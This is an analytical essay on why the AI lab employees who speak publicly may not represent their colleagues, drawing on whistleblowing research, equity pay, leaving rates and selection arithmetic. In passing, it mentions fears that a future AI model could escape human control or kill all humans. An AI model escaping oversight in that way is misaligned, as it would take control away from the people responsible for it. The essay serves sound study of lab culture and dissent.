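# Selection effects in which AI lab employees speak publicly

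## The public record as a sample of lab employees

Much of what outsiders know about working life at the few companies that build the most capable AI systems comes from current and former employees who decided to talk about it. Some posted a letter on the day they resigned. Others gave interviews, signed petitions, testified in court or passed documents to a reporter. They are a self-selected sample, and their colleagues who said nothing may or may not agree with them. This limits what a reader can infer about a whole company from, for example, three angry resignations in a month.

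### The companies and their staff

The companies that matter most here, known as frontier labs, are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI unit. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models.

Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). OpenAI had roughly 4,500, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart *OpenAI* (2026), last updated in July. That number may be out of date, because in March Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of the year. Google DeepMind had 5,600, according to Woo's year-old chart *Google DeepMind* (2025). The three figures total about 15,400 people, excluding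 Meta and xAI.

Many lab employees are new. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its staff in September 2026 had joined within the previous 21 months. Someone who left in 2024 and speaks now is describing a much smaller company. Lab employees are also not all scientists, as the hiring plan that Fortune described covered product development, engineering and sales as well as research. However, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) attributes much of the public dissent to a "small cadre of elite AI researchers".

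### Kinds of public statement

From here on, a public speaker is any current or former employee whose statement about their lab is publicly available, even if anonymous. The resignation statement is the most familiar kind. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, posted his farewell letter on X, warning that "the world is in peril". The same week, Zoë Hitzig announced her departure from OpenAI in a New York Times essay about its advertising strategy. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) covered both, along with two xAI co-founders who had quit within 24 hours of each other, but it quoted neither co-founder. A departure without a statement reveals little about a person's opinion of the company. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reported that David Robinson of OpenAI's Safety Systems team quit in September and did explain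 himself, criticising the company in The Atlantic.

Current lab employees also speak publicly. Tomek Korbak, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote on X on 11 September 2026 that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes him and his colleague Mikita Balesni, who put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. Staff also sign open letters, such as the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which has more than 1,000 signatures.

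Friendly statements get less press but are easy to find. OpenAI's website has a section for essays about the future of the economy. In one of them, *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski describe managing teams at the company from the age of twenty-four. They say the views are their own, not OpenAI's. Interviews with senior people are often friendly too. For example, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained on CNBC why two executive departures were not a sign of turbulence.

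The origin of other material is harder to establish. Reporters quote unnamed people, and a phrase like "two people with direct knowledge of the matter", which the Financial Times used for OpenAI's hiring plan, doesn't show whether either person works there. Leaked documents may not come from employees either. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, discussed the leaked text of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to outsiders, any of whom could have leaked it. Court filings can contain voluntary sworn statements, but courts can also compel testimony and order companies to hand over emails, so some of the people quoted never chose to speak. Books usually combine several of these sources and are published last.

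A critic here is a current or former employee who has serious objections to the lab's conduct, whether or not they have voiced them. Korbak's post clearly expresses such objections. Balesni's post, taken alone, is a forecast about AI, and someone could agree with it while thinking their own employer the most careful lab. Sharma wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" but did not specify why he was leaving. Counting every gloomy post as an attack on the employer would overstate the number of critics.

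### Pay in shares

Pay is relevant to who speaks publicly because the labs give much of it as equity, meaning a stake in the company. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025, at a cost of about £2.3 million each, according to its accounts as reported in Ingham (2026), *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026), an article from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, breaks the total down into £87 million of salaries and £168 million of share-based pay. The share-based figure is an accounting charge for the year, and nobody received that sum in cash.

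Equity comes in two common forms. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, called the exercise price. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once certain conditions hold. Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of $2.89, according to IBTimes UK. If a share is worth $83, an option at that price gains its holder about $80 before tax.

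Employees come to own this equity over time, on a vesting schedule. A cliff is the minimum time they must work before any of it vests. Suppose a company grants a new engineer 4,800 shares over four years with a one-year cliff. If she leaves after eleven months, she gets none of them. At twelve months 1,200 shares vest at once, and another 100 vest each month after that. At the end of June 2026, the shares covered by Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than their total exercise price. Vested options accounted for $50.1 billion of that, and the rest was still subject to vesting conditions.

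Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so the company may organise a tender offer, in which staff can offer some of their shares to investors. OpenAI shareholders, including current and former employees, reportedly sold about $6.6 billion worth in October 2025, when the company was valued at $500 billion. Sacra, an investment-research firm, describes another sale of roughly $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out listing on an exchange in 2026. Until the company lists, such sales are in practice the only way for its staff to turn shares into cash, according to Dagens PS. Anthropic completed a tender offer in April 2026 at $25.91 a share.

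Seven months later Anthropic went public, at $83. A listing usually brings a lockup, a period in which employees and other early holders may not sell. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that the lockup lasts up to 180 days for most existing holders and up to 365 for the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5%. Employees other than the founders could still sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, 19 November, and eligible holders may sell a further 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta went public long ago, so tender offers and listing lockups matter mostly at OpenAI and Anthropic.

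### Selection effects and the odds formula

A selection effect occurs when the thing being measured affects who enters a sample, making the sample differ from its population. Here the thing being measured is employees' opinion of their employer, which plausibly affects whether they speak publicly. If employees tossed coins to decide whether to talk to the press, a dozen speakers might give a lopsided picture by chance, but a few hundred would come close to the truth. With a selection effect, the picture can be just as lopsided with a few hundred speakers as with a dozen.

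The arithmetic needs one more term. The speaking rate of a group is the share of its members who speak publicly in a given period. Multiply the number of critics by their speaking rate and the result is the number of critics among the speakers; do the same for everybody else, and divide one by the other:

odds that a speaker is a critic = (critics ÷ other staff) × (critics' speaking rate ÷ other staff's speaking rate)

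Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 200 are critics. If 5% of the critics and 0.25% of the other staff speak publicly in a given year, the speakers are 10 critics and 2 others. Critics then make up 83% of the speakers but 20% of the staff. The ratio of critics to others among the speakers is 5 to 1, which is the ratio in the whole staff (200 to 800, or 0.25) multiplied by the ratio of the speaking rates (5% to 0.25%, or 20).

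Only the ratio of the two rates affects that percentage. If both groups spoke ten times as often, there would be 120 speakers instead of 12, and 83% would still be critics. A rising number of statements therefore does not, on its own, make the sample more representative, and it may not mean that more people object.

Before putting real numbers into the formula, researchers have to decide who belongs to the population and what counts as speaking. If former employees count among the speakers, the population has to include silent former employees, who are missing from a headcount of current staff. A tally of resignation letters will show almost no contented speakers, whereas one that includes every cheerful post about a product launch might show more contented speakers than critics.

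### Two rival expectations

Many people expect the public record to exaggerate discontent, because contented employees have no particular reason to say they are content. Press attention could add to the effect. In the CNBC interview reported in Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits*, Brockman argued that OpenAI is so much in the spotlight that "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise". He has an obvious interest in saying this, and he was discussing the departures of a chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, not safety researchers. The mechanism is still plausible, because an unhappy researcher's resignation letter can make national news, while the press does not report that several thousand other employees stayed in their jobs.

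The opposite expectation is that the record understates discontent, because contracts, money and fear keep critics quiet. The contracts include the exit agreement that brought OpenAI public criticism in 2024. Dismissals may be one source of fear. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers, whom the press identified as Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had been posting about AI safety in the preceding weeks. In a public letter, they wrote that they feared the way the company talked about their dismissal had chilled its culture of open disagreement, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over alleged breach of trust* (2026). OpenAI answered that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot yet tell which account is right, but the firings may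 discourage employees from speaking either way, since colleagues who only suspect that the posts played a part have a reason to stop posting.

However, fear does not affect all employees equally. Curi describes top researchers as so scarce that they have enormous leverage over their employers, with favourable vesting schedules and mostly loose rules about what they may post. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there publicly endorsed his concerns. A recruiter or accountant at the same company may share those worries but have much less protection.

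Both expectations could be right about the same lab. The table uses the same 200 critics and 800 other staff and changes only the rates at which each group speaks, all of which are invented.

| Situation | Critics who speak | Others who speak | Critics' share of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10 (5%) | 2 (0.25%) | 83% |
| Critics have less to fear | 40 (20%) | 2 (0.25%) | 95% |
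| Both groups speak equally readily | 10 (5%) | 40 (5%) | 20% |
| Critics mostly silent, others post often | 1 (0.5%) | 40 (5%) | 2% |

Suppose 20% of the critics would speak if contracts and fear didn't deter them, but only 5% do. Silencing has then removed 30 critics from the record, but critics still make up 83% of the speakers because contented staff rarely speak. The silencing makes the sample more representative, though still far from accurate. Critics' share of the speakers falls below their share of the staff only when they are less likely to speak than everyone else.

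People who call the record exaggerated are usually thinking of the proportion of critics, while people who call it understated are often thinking of the number who stay silent. In the original example, a reader who took the twelve speakers as typical would think critics were about four times as common as they are, even though only one critic in twenty had spoken.

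## What research on whistleblowers shows about who speaks out

Researchers have studied whistleblowers in government agencies and large companies since about 1980. Their findings help estimate the rate at which critics speak, which is one term of the odds formula. None of the studies below measured how often contented employees speak, so they cannot show on their own whether a lab's public record exaggerates discontent.

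In a widely used definition from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), a whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control to somebody who may be able to act, whether inside the organisation or at a regulator or newspaper. An employee who only suggests improvements to a practice he dislikes is dissenting but not whistleblowing. Several of the lab employees who have spoken publicly are borderline cases. Hitzig's resignation essay, for example, was about OpenAI's advertising strategy, and colleagues could disagree about whether that strategy is illegitimate or merely unwise.

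### Where people drop out

Near and Miceli treat whistleblowing as a series of decisions. An employee who notices something must first decide whether it is wrong, which is easier when the evidence is clear and the activity conflicts with her values. Then she must decide whether to report it, which Near and Miceli expected people to do only if they thought the matter serious, knew where to complain and believed that a complaint would work. Her decision also depends on the personal harm she risks and on the job she holds. An internal auditor may have a formal duty to report, while an engineer may feel accountable only in a general way. If an internal complaint achieves nothing, the whistleblower may then complain to someone outside the organization.

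Surveys of US federal employees suggest that most of those who know of misconduct do not report it. In December 1980, about 45% of the roughly 8,600 employees from 15 agencies who answered a questionnaire said they had observed illegal or wasteful activity, according to *Whistleblowing and the Federal Employee* (1981). In a 1983 survey, 69% of the employees who knew of misconduct did not report it, as GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later noted. If the 1980 rate still held in 1983, about 450 of every 1,000 employees observed misconduct and about 140 reported it. Some of those 140 will have told only someone in their own agency.

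In 1983, the most common reason for staying silent, given by 53%, was that nothing would be done. Near and Miceli similarly report that in 1980 about 80% of respondents put effectiveness among the two things that would most motivate them to report, while about 40% chose protection from retaliation. Drawing on later research, *A Word to the Wise* (Miceli, Near and Dworkin, 2009) says that most employees who see wrongdoing do not act, in many cases because they think nobody can or will correct it, and that they are often right.

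A 2011 survey of American workers found a much higher reporting rate. According to a summary by CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, 65% of the workers who had witnessed wrongdoing reported it, and 46% of those who kept quiet cited fear of retaliation. The two surveys are 28 years apart and may have counted different things as a report, so they give only a rough range for the reporting rate, from about three in ten to two in three.

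Colleagues and managers may account for some of that variation. In one of the studies described in the University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts*, half of the employees who had seen unethical behaviour reported it to management. The share was 65% among those who rated both their supervisor and their co-workers as highly ethical, and 40% among those who rated either low. This is a correlation, and employees may rate a good manager more highly because they have just complained to that manager.

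These surveys don't show how many people who complain internally later complain to an outsider. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines that step in well-known cases. Half of the 30 whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation and half first told an outsider. At least 25 ended up telling an outsider, so at least ten of the 15 who began inside later went outside. At least 77% of the insiders spoke while they still worked at the organisation. At the AI labs, by contrast, the most familiar kind of public statement is the resignation statement.

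### Who gets into a collection of cases

Beri, at the University of Oxford, and Baker, at the research organisation RAND, studied past whistleblowing cases to inform the design of a government office that would receive tips about AI companies. They chose cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, which works with whistleblowers in the US. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence (20%) and energy (17%). The most common kinds of wrongdoing are fraud and safety violations.

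The researchers spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, newspaper reports and academic work. The fields covered the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the first and last tips, and the motives. Where they could not establish a fact, they gave a range. For example, 15 of the 30 whistleblowers had a postgraduate degree and the education of another five was unknown, so the share with such a degree is between 50% and 67%.

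Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, sampled frauds rather than famous people. They took shareholder lawsuits against large US companies from 1996 to 2004 and removed the weak ones, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first revealed the fraud. In 152 cases, somebody other than the company's management or board did. Employees accounted for 26 of those, or 17%, more than any other group. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, accounted for 7%.

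The press calls Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, because they looked for whoever first helped bring the fraud to light, not the most famous insider. This method may undercount employees, since a worker who secretly tipped off a reporter would be recorded as "media".

Both collections contain only disclosures that became known. Beri and Baker's collection is narrower, because it includes only whistleblowers who succeeded and then became famous enough to be listed. They report that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Few of the other tipsters are likely to appear on any list.

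Beri and Baker acknowledge this and tried to compensate by noting what they could find about colleagues who kept quiet, but they judged that information too sparse and imprecise to release. Without a proper comparison group, a trait that most whistleblowers share explains little. If 87% of whistleblowers and 87% of their silent colleagues had moral reasons to speak, those reasons would not explain who spoke.

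### Rank and reputation

People often picture whistleblowers as disgruntled employees on the margins of the company. *Whistle-Blowing* (Near and Miceli, 1996) reviews research on whether they are "really crackpots". The evidence on whether whistleblowers have low standing differs from the evidence on whether they are resentful.

The cases fairly clearly contradict the image of whistleblowers as low-ranking employees. At least 90% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were insiders, and roughly 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives. Their average age was 45. Dyck and colleagues examined 27 employee cases in detail, and the whistleblower was named in 17. Those named included a chief executive, a chief financial officer, a corporate controller, an assistant treasurer and two engineers. Only one was a trainee.

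People of high standing are even more overrepresented among stock analysts who expose fraud at the companies they follow from outside. Half of the 20 analysts who exposed a fraud were already in a prestigious annual ranking, compared with 9.8% of the 397 other analysts who covered the same companies. Dyck and colleagues suggest that an accusation may be credible only when the accuser already has a reputation.

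Senior people see more of what a company does, and journalists and regulators take them more seriously, so they would dominate a list of successful whistleblowers even if junior staff complained just as often. The case collections can therefore show that not all whistleblowers are marginal, but they can't show the typical rank of everyone who complains. The Center for Positive Organizations' *David Mayer and Scott DeRue in Harvard Business Review* (2016) reports that lower-ranking people who speak out often draw their co-workers' disapproval, while colleagues tend to see higher-ranking ones as leaders.

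Broader research points the same way, though less firmly. HR Daily Advisor, a trade publication, lists longer service, higher pay and more education among the factors associated with more whistleblowing. In 1985, Near and Miceli expected youth, self-esteem and initiative to make people more likely to report. But Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in a passage from *Whistleblowing in Organizations* quoted in *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media*, suggested that older, longer-serving employees at a higher level are more likely to have the commitment and power to speak up.

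A meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were all more strongly related to people's stated intention to blow the whistle than to actual whistleblowing. A personality profile based on hypothetical questions is therefore a weak guide to who will actually speak out.

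Stated willingness to blow the whistle can also look far higher than the rate at which people do it. Miceli and colleagues cite a survey of employees at multinational companies in which 86% of the British respondents said they would feel comfortable blowing the whistle. Only 31% of the US federal employees who knew of misconduct in 1983 had reported it. The comparison is loose because the populations are different. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, notes that scholars often repeat the worry that hypothetical answers may not match behaviour, but have rarely tested it.

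### Grudges, principles and money

The stereotype of the resentful whistleblower has more support. Beri and Baker found signs of a grudge in ten of their 30 cases and could not tell in another nine, so the share is between 33% and 63%. Dyck and colleagues list vengeance as a possible benefit in three of their 17 named cases. They also found five cases in which the whistleblower sued for wrongful dismissal, but could not tell whether the employee was fired for complaining internally or blew the whistle as revenge for being fired.

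A whistleblower can have both a grudge and a moral motive. Beri and Baker saw a moral motive in at least 26 of the 30 cases, so at least six people had both. Resentment may also develop during the process, because someone who raises a problem in good faith and sees nothing change has a new reason to be angry with the employer.

The figure of 26 out of 30 is surprisingly high, and Beri and Baker invite scepticism about it. Whistleblowers have an interest in looking noble, so they compared several accounts of each case and weighed what the person stood to gain. They also cite an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who ranked integrity, justice and altruism as their top motives although they stood to receive a share of any money recovered. This offers some support, but those motives were self-reported. A list of notable whistleblowers probably also favours people the public admires,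 and may leave out those who acted purely out of spite.

Money has a clearer effect than one might expect from these motives. US law allows a person who reveals a fraud against the government to sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These qui tam suits are far more available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample (7 of 17), compared with 14% of the other frauds (19 of 135).

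Seven cases is a small sample, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and how hierarchical each industry was. Healthcare also did not have the higher share of frivolous lawsuits that one would expect if rewards mostly attracted liars. Only 27% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers had a financial motive, but just four of the 30 had used a legal process that could have paid them.

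### Retaliation and anonymity

Estimates of how often employers punish whistleblowers range from about a fifth to four-fifths of cases. The federal figures come from surveys by the US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB). MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reports the earlier figures, and an article by Moore of Federal News Network reports those for 1992 and 2010.

| Who | What happened to them | Source |
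|---|---|---|
| Federal employees who reported, 1983 | 53% said nothing happened | MSPB |
| Federal employees who reported, 1992 and 2010 | About 36% faced retaliation or a threat of it | Moore |
| US workers who reported, 2011 | 22% said they experienced retaliation | CFA Institute |
| Well-known whistleblowers, 1978–2020 | 57–67% suffered retaliation | Beri and Baker |
| Named employees who exposed corporate fraud, 1996–2004 | 82% lost the job, quit under duress or had their duties changed significantly | Dyck and colleagues |

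The low figures come from surveys of ordinary workers, many of whom will have spoken only to a manager. The high ones come from people who exposed their employer. An open accusation probably provokes a harsher response, but selection also pushes the low figures down and the high ones up. The federal surveys went to current federal employees, so they miss anyone who lost a job over a complaint and left government. A list of famous cases over-represents people who were punished, because punishment makes a case more dramatic. Four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers received death threats, which can hardly be typical of people who report wrongdoing at work.

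Dyck and colleagues also note that the people who spoke presumably expected to gain more than they would lose. Those with the most to lose are more likely to have stayed silent, so even an 82% rate may understate what the average employee would have suffered by speaking out.

Anonymity also complicates the survey figures, because an employer cannot easily punish a person it has not identified. In the 1983 federal survey, 41% of those who reported said that nobody had identified them as the source, up from 24% in 1980 at the same 14 agencies. Nothing happened to 53% of those who reported. If that group included everyone who was unidentified, then something happened to 47 of every 59 identified people, or 80%, compared with 47% of everyone who reported. The 80% is an upper limit, and what happened was not necessarily punishment.

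Only 13% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers sought anonymity, whereas whistleblowers concealed their identity in 37% of the employee fraud cases. Beri and Baker attribute their low figure partly to stress, which may have impaired people's judgement, and partly to their sampling, since a case with a known hero makes a better news story. Two of the four who sought anonymity later lost it.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that context was probably the best predictor of retaliation. If so, the same complaint could bring retaliation at one company but not at another. Miceli and colleagues conclude that threats fail to discourage many whistleblowers and drive some to the media or other outsiders, as happened with Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco industry. An employer that threatens whistleblowers could therefore have fewer internal complaints and more public ones.

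### Which findings apply to AI labs

The finding about futility probably applies to AI labs too, because it isn't specific to any industry. A researcher who believes the lab's leaders will not change course has the most common reason for silence in the 1983 survey, even if she has nothing to fear. Access to information should also matter at labs. People who train and test models see problems that recruiters do not, so they will probably be overrepresented among employees who speak publicly, even if recruiters are just as worried.

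Some AI lab employees have unusual power because their skills are scarce. Near and Miceli expected people to report more readily when they had other job prospects, and employers to retaliate more readily against people they could do without. A sought-after AI researcher has better job prospects and is harder to replace than most of the managers in the fraud cases, so the highly ranked stock analysts may be a closer comparison. Dyck and colleagues' 82% figure for retaliation is therefore a poor guide to what such a researcher would face, although it may be more accurate for a lab's finance staff.

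High pay discourages lab employees from speaking out, although higher pay goes with more whistleblowing in general. Few people in the older studies can have had as much to lose as a lab employee with millions of dollars in unvested shares. Beri and Baker think that AI whistleblowers may therefore need larger rewards than the 10% to 30% of a penalty that the SEC pays. But if the lab has broken no law, there is no penalty to share, and employees don't have the financial incentive that seems to have worked in healthcare.

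The biggest difference between AI lab employees and the whistleblowers in these studies is the nature of the harm. The frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample had already led to lawsuits, and at least 90% of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. A lab employee who fears that a future model will escape human control has no comparable evidence, and the work that worries him may be legal. In Near and Miceli's model, people are less likely to conclude that anything is wrong when the evidence is ambiguous, so more lab employees should drop out at this first decision. Those who speak may have seen much the same things as their silent colleagues and differ mainly in what they expect from AI. If so, their statements are a worse guide to staff opinion than a fraud whistleblower's would be.

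Social ties could discourage or encourage speaking out. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, which may worsen the social consequences of speaking. Bergemann argues that a cohesive group makes whistleblowing less likely when the wrongdoer belongs to it. A safety researcher may therefore find it hard to accuse a teammate but much easier to criticise executives whom the whole team distrusts. Coxon received endorsements from colleagues still at Anthropic, which suggests that a critic can find support inside a lab.

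Labs are also smaller than the organisations in most of the famous cases. The median employer in Beri and Baker's sample had about 38,000 staff, more than twice as many as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. An anonymous source at a lab may be easier to identify because fewer people could have known a given fact.

Employees who dislike what they see can leave instead of speaking out. Dyck and colleagues concluded from the Enron case that the best way to protect one's reputation is to change jobs as soon as possible and not blow the whistle. Changing jobs is unusually easy for a researcher with offers from rival labs, so some critics will choose exit over voice, in the economist Albert Hirschman's terms.

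## Who leaves the labs, and how exit changes both groups

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people respond when an organisation they work for or buy from gets worse. They can leave (exit), or complain and try to improve it (voice). One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which gave poor service for years despite competition from lorries. Hirschman argued that the competition had made improvement less likely, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, sent their goods by road instead. Because the state covered the railway's losses, their departure reduced complaints without putting much financial pressure on its managers.

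Employees can behave like those customers. Critics with offers from rival labs leave, while colleagues who mind less or have nowhere better to work stay. When leaving is easy, the people most able to object therefore tend to go. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, covers whatever delays them, such as affection for the lab or a belief that they can still change it.

He also described organisations whose output affects everybody. A member who quits one still has to live with that output, and may resign to fight it from outside. A lab employee who expects AI to cause a catastrophe is in that position. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 specifically so that he could speak freely about the risks. Leaving makes it easier for people like Hinton to speak, so former employees can be both unusually critical and unusually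 vocal.

### A worked example of differential exit

Differential exit means that critics and other employees leave at different rates. Suppose that in one year, 30% of the critics and 10% of the other employees leave the lab from the earlier example, which has 1,000 people, including 200 critics.

| Group | Critics | Others | Critics' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start of the year | 200 | 800 | 20% |
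| People who left | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| People who stayed | 140 | 720 | 16% |

If a researcher interviews all 140 leavers and all of them answer honestly, she will find that 43% are critics, more than twice the share among the staff before they left. Applying that figure to the whole staff would overstate the share of critics, even though no leaver was reluctant to talk.

A survey of the remaining staff would find 16% discontented. That is correct for current staff, but it understates discontent among everyone who worked there during the year. If the lab had run the same survey a year earlier, its managers could truthfully announce that discontent had fallen from 20% to 16%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

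The distortion is larger among those who leave because there are fewer of them. It builds up slowly among those who stay. With the same leaving rates and no hiring, critics would make up 13% of the staff after a second year.

These effects all reverse if critics are less likely than their colleagues to leave. Some may stay because they want someone safety-minded involved in the lab's decisions. If 5% of critics and 10% of other employees left, critics would make up only 11% of the leavers but 21% of those who stayed, so the views of former employees would understate the discontent among the lab's staff.

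### Leaving rates at each lab

No lab publishes leaving rates by employees' opinion of the company. The best-known overall figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which calculated how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. The right-hand column below gives the constant yearly leaving rate that would produce each figure.

| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent yearly leaving rate |
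|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% |

SignalFire took its data from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may forget to update after leaving. It excluded xAI because the company was too new, and it could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of Meta. The Anthropic figure also describes a very young company. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* says the figure covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, whereas Fortune (2025) said they were hired over the last two years, in which case many would have had little time to leave. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that small headcounts and short histories make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess.

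For comparison, SignalFire (2026) put attrition at about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales and design staff, apparently at a group of twelve large technology companies. Anthropic and DeepMind are close to that range, and OpenAI is above it. But the lab figures track new recruits, who probably leave faster than established employees, so this difference in method may explain part of the gap.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) presents more recent data from Zeki, a British data company. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, excluding managers and non-technical staff. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

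A company that doubles in size every year will have a high ratio even if many people leave, so a high ratio doesn't show that employees are content. Zeki also estimates that technical headcount has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI since 2022. If that growth held in 2025, Anthropic's ratio of 22 would mean that it lost people equal to about 7% of its technical staff at the start of the year. The equivalent figure for OpenAI would be about 21%. That threefold difference is still large, but smaller than the fourfold gap between the ratios.

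### The safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024

The clearest sign that some groups leave a lab at higher rates than others is the departure of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers. They worked on controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), the highly capable future systems OpenAI aims to build. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had himself resigned that April, said that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained in August. About 14 people, or 47%, had left within months.

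That is roughly two and a half times the yearly rate for OpenAI as a whole in SignalFire's data, and close to the invented ratio of three in the example above. The measurement is weak because Kokotajlo is a critic, he was estimating, and a few people more or less would change the result considerably in such a small group. He described the leavers as "individually giving up" but could not speak for all of their reasons. Working on safety is also only a proxy for objecting to the company. Obsolete's *End of an Era* later cited Fortune for the claim that more than half of the group had left, but Goldman had written "nearly half".

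OpenAI also broke up teams as people left. It dissolved its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than humans, after the team's co-leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May. Some of its members moved to similar work elsewhere in the company. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage resigned in October and said OpenAI was disbanding his AGI Readiness team and moving its staff to other teams. A later survey of OpenAI's safety teams would have missed the people who had moved as well as those who had left.

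### What Sharma and Hitzig alleged

Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter of February 2026 is much more favorable to Anthropic than the headlines about it. The letter, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic* under the name mrinank, praises his colleagues' integrity and kindness and says he had achieved what he wanted there. He warned of peril from several interconnected crises, including AI. He criticizes Anthropic without naming a decision, product or manager, saying that people there constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most and that he has seen the same difficulty in himself and in society.

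Sharma says in a footnote that he had written about those pressures in more detail in two internal documents, which he would have liked to share but couldn't because of confidentiality agreements. The letter is therefore harder to classify, since he may have had a specific complaint that he could not make. He also said that he had expected only to say goodbye and then go quiet, and that the attention surprised him. Lichtenberg reports that Sharma's post reached about a million views within 48 hours.

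Zoë Hitzig had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models. In an essay that DT Next reprinted from The New York Times, she argued that people had told ChatGPT their most private thoughts because they believed it had no ulterior motive, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow those rules but feared that later ones would not, because the revenue would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules.

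She did not think ads were unethical, and she also conceded that they could fund access for people who cannot afford a subscription. Her most serious factual claim about current practice was that OpenAI already optimised ChatGPT for daily use, but she based it on others' reports and did not claim to have seen it firsthand. A former employee's essay can therefore contain fairly little inside information.

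Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left xAI that week, which meant that half of its founders had gone. Tech Brew (2026) called their farewell posts "amicable-sounding". Entrepreneur nevertheless included them among four departures it used to illustrate that prominent researchers "aren't leaving quietly" and were raising red flags. Of the four, one had made a specific criticism of the employer, one had expressed general unease, and two had said friendly goodbyes.

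### People who left quietly or on good terms

Several people whom the press counts as safety departures spoke well of OpenAI when they left. Lichtenberg lists Sutskever's resignation among notable safety-motivated exits, but Sutskever wrote in his farewell post that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI safely. John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He wrote that a lack of support for such work at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Either man may have been tactful. Sutskever soon founded his own AI company, which had raised $1 billion by September, according to Fortune (2024), and a founder has practical reasons to avoid a quarrel.

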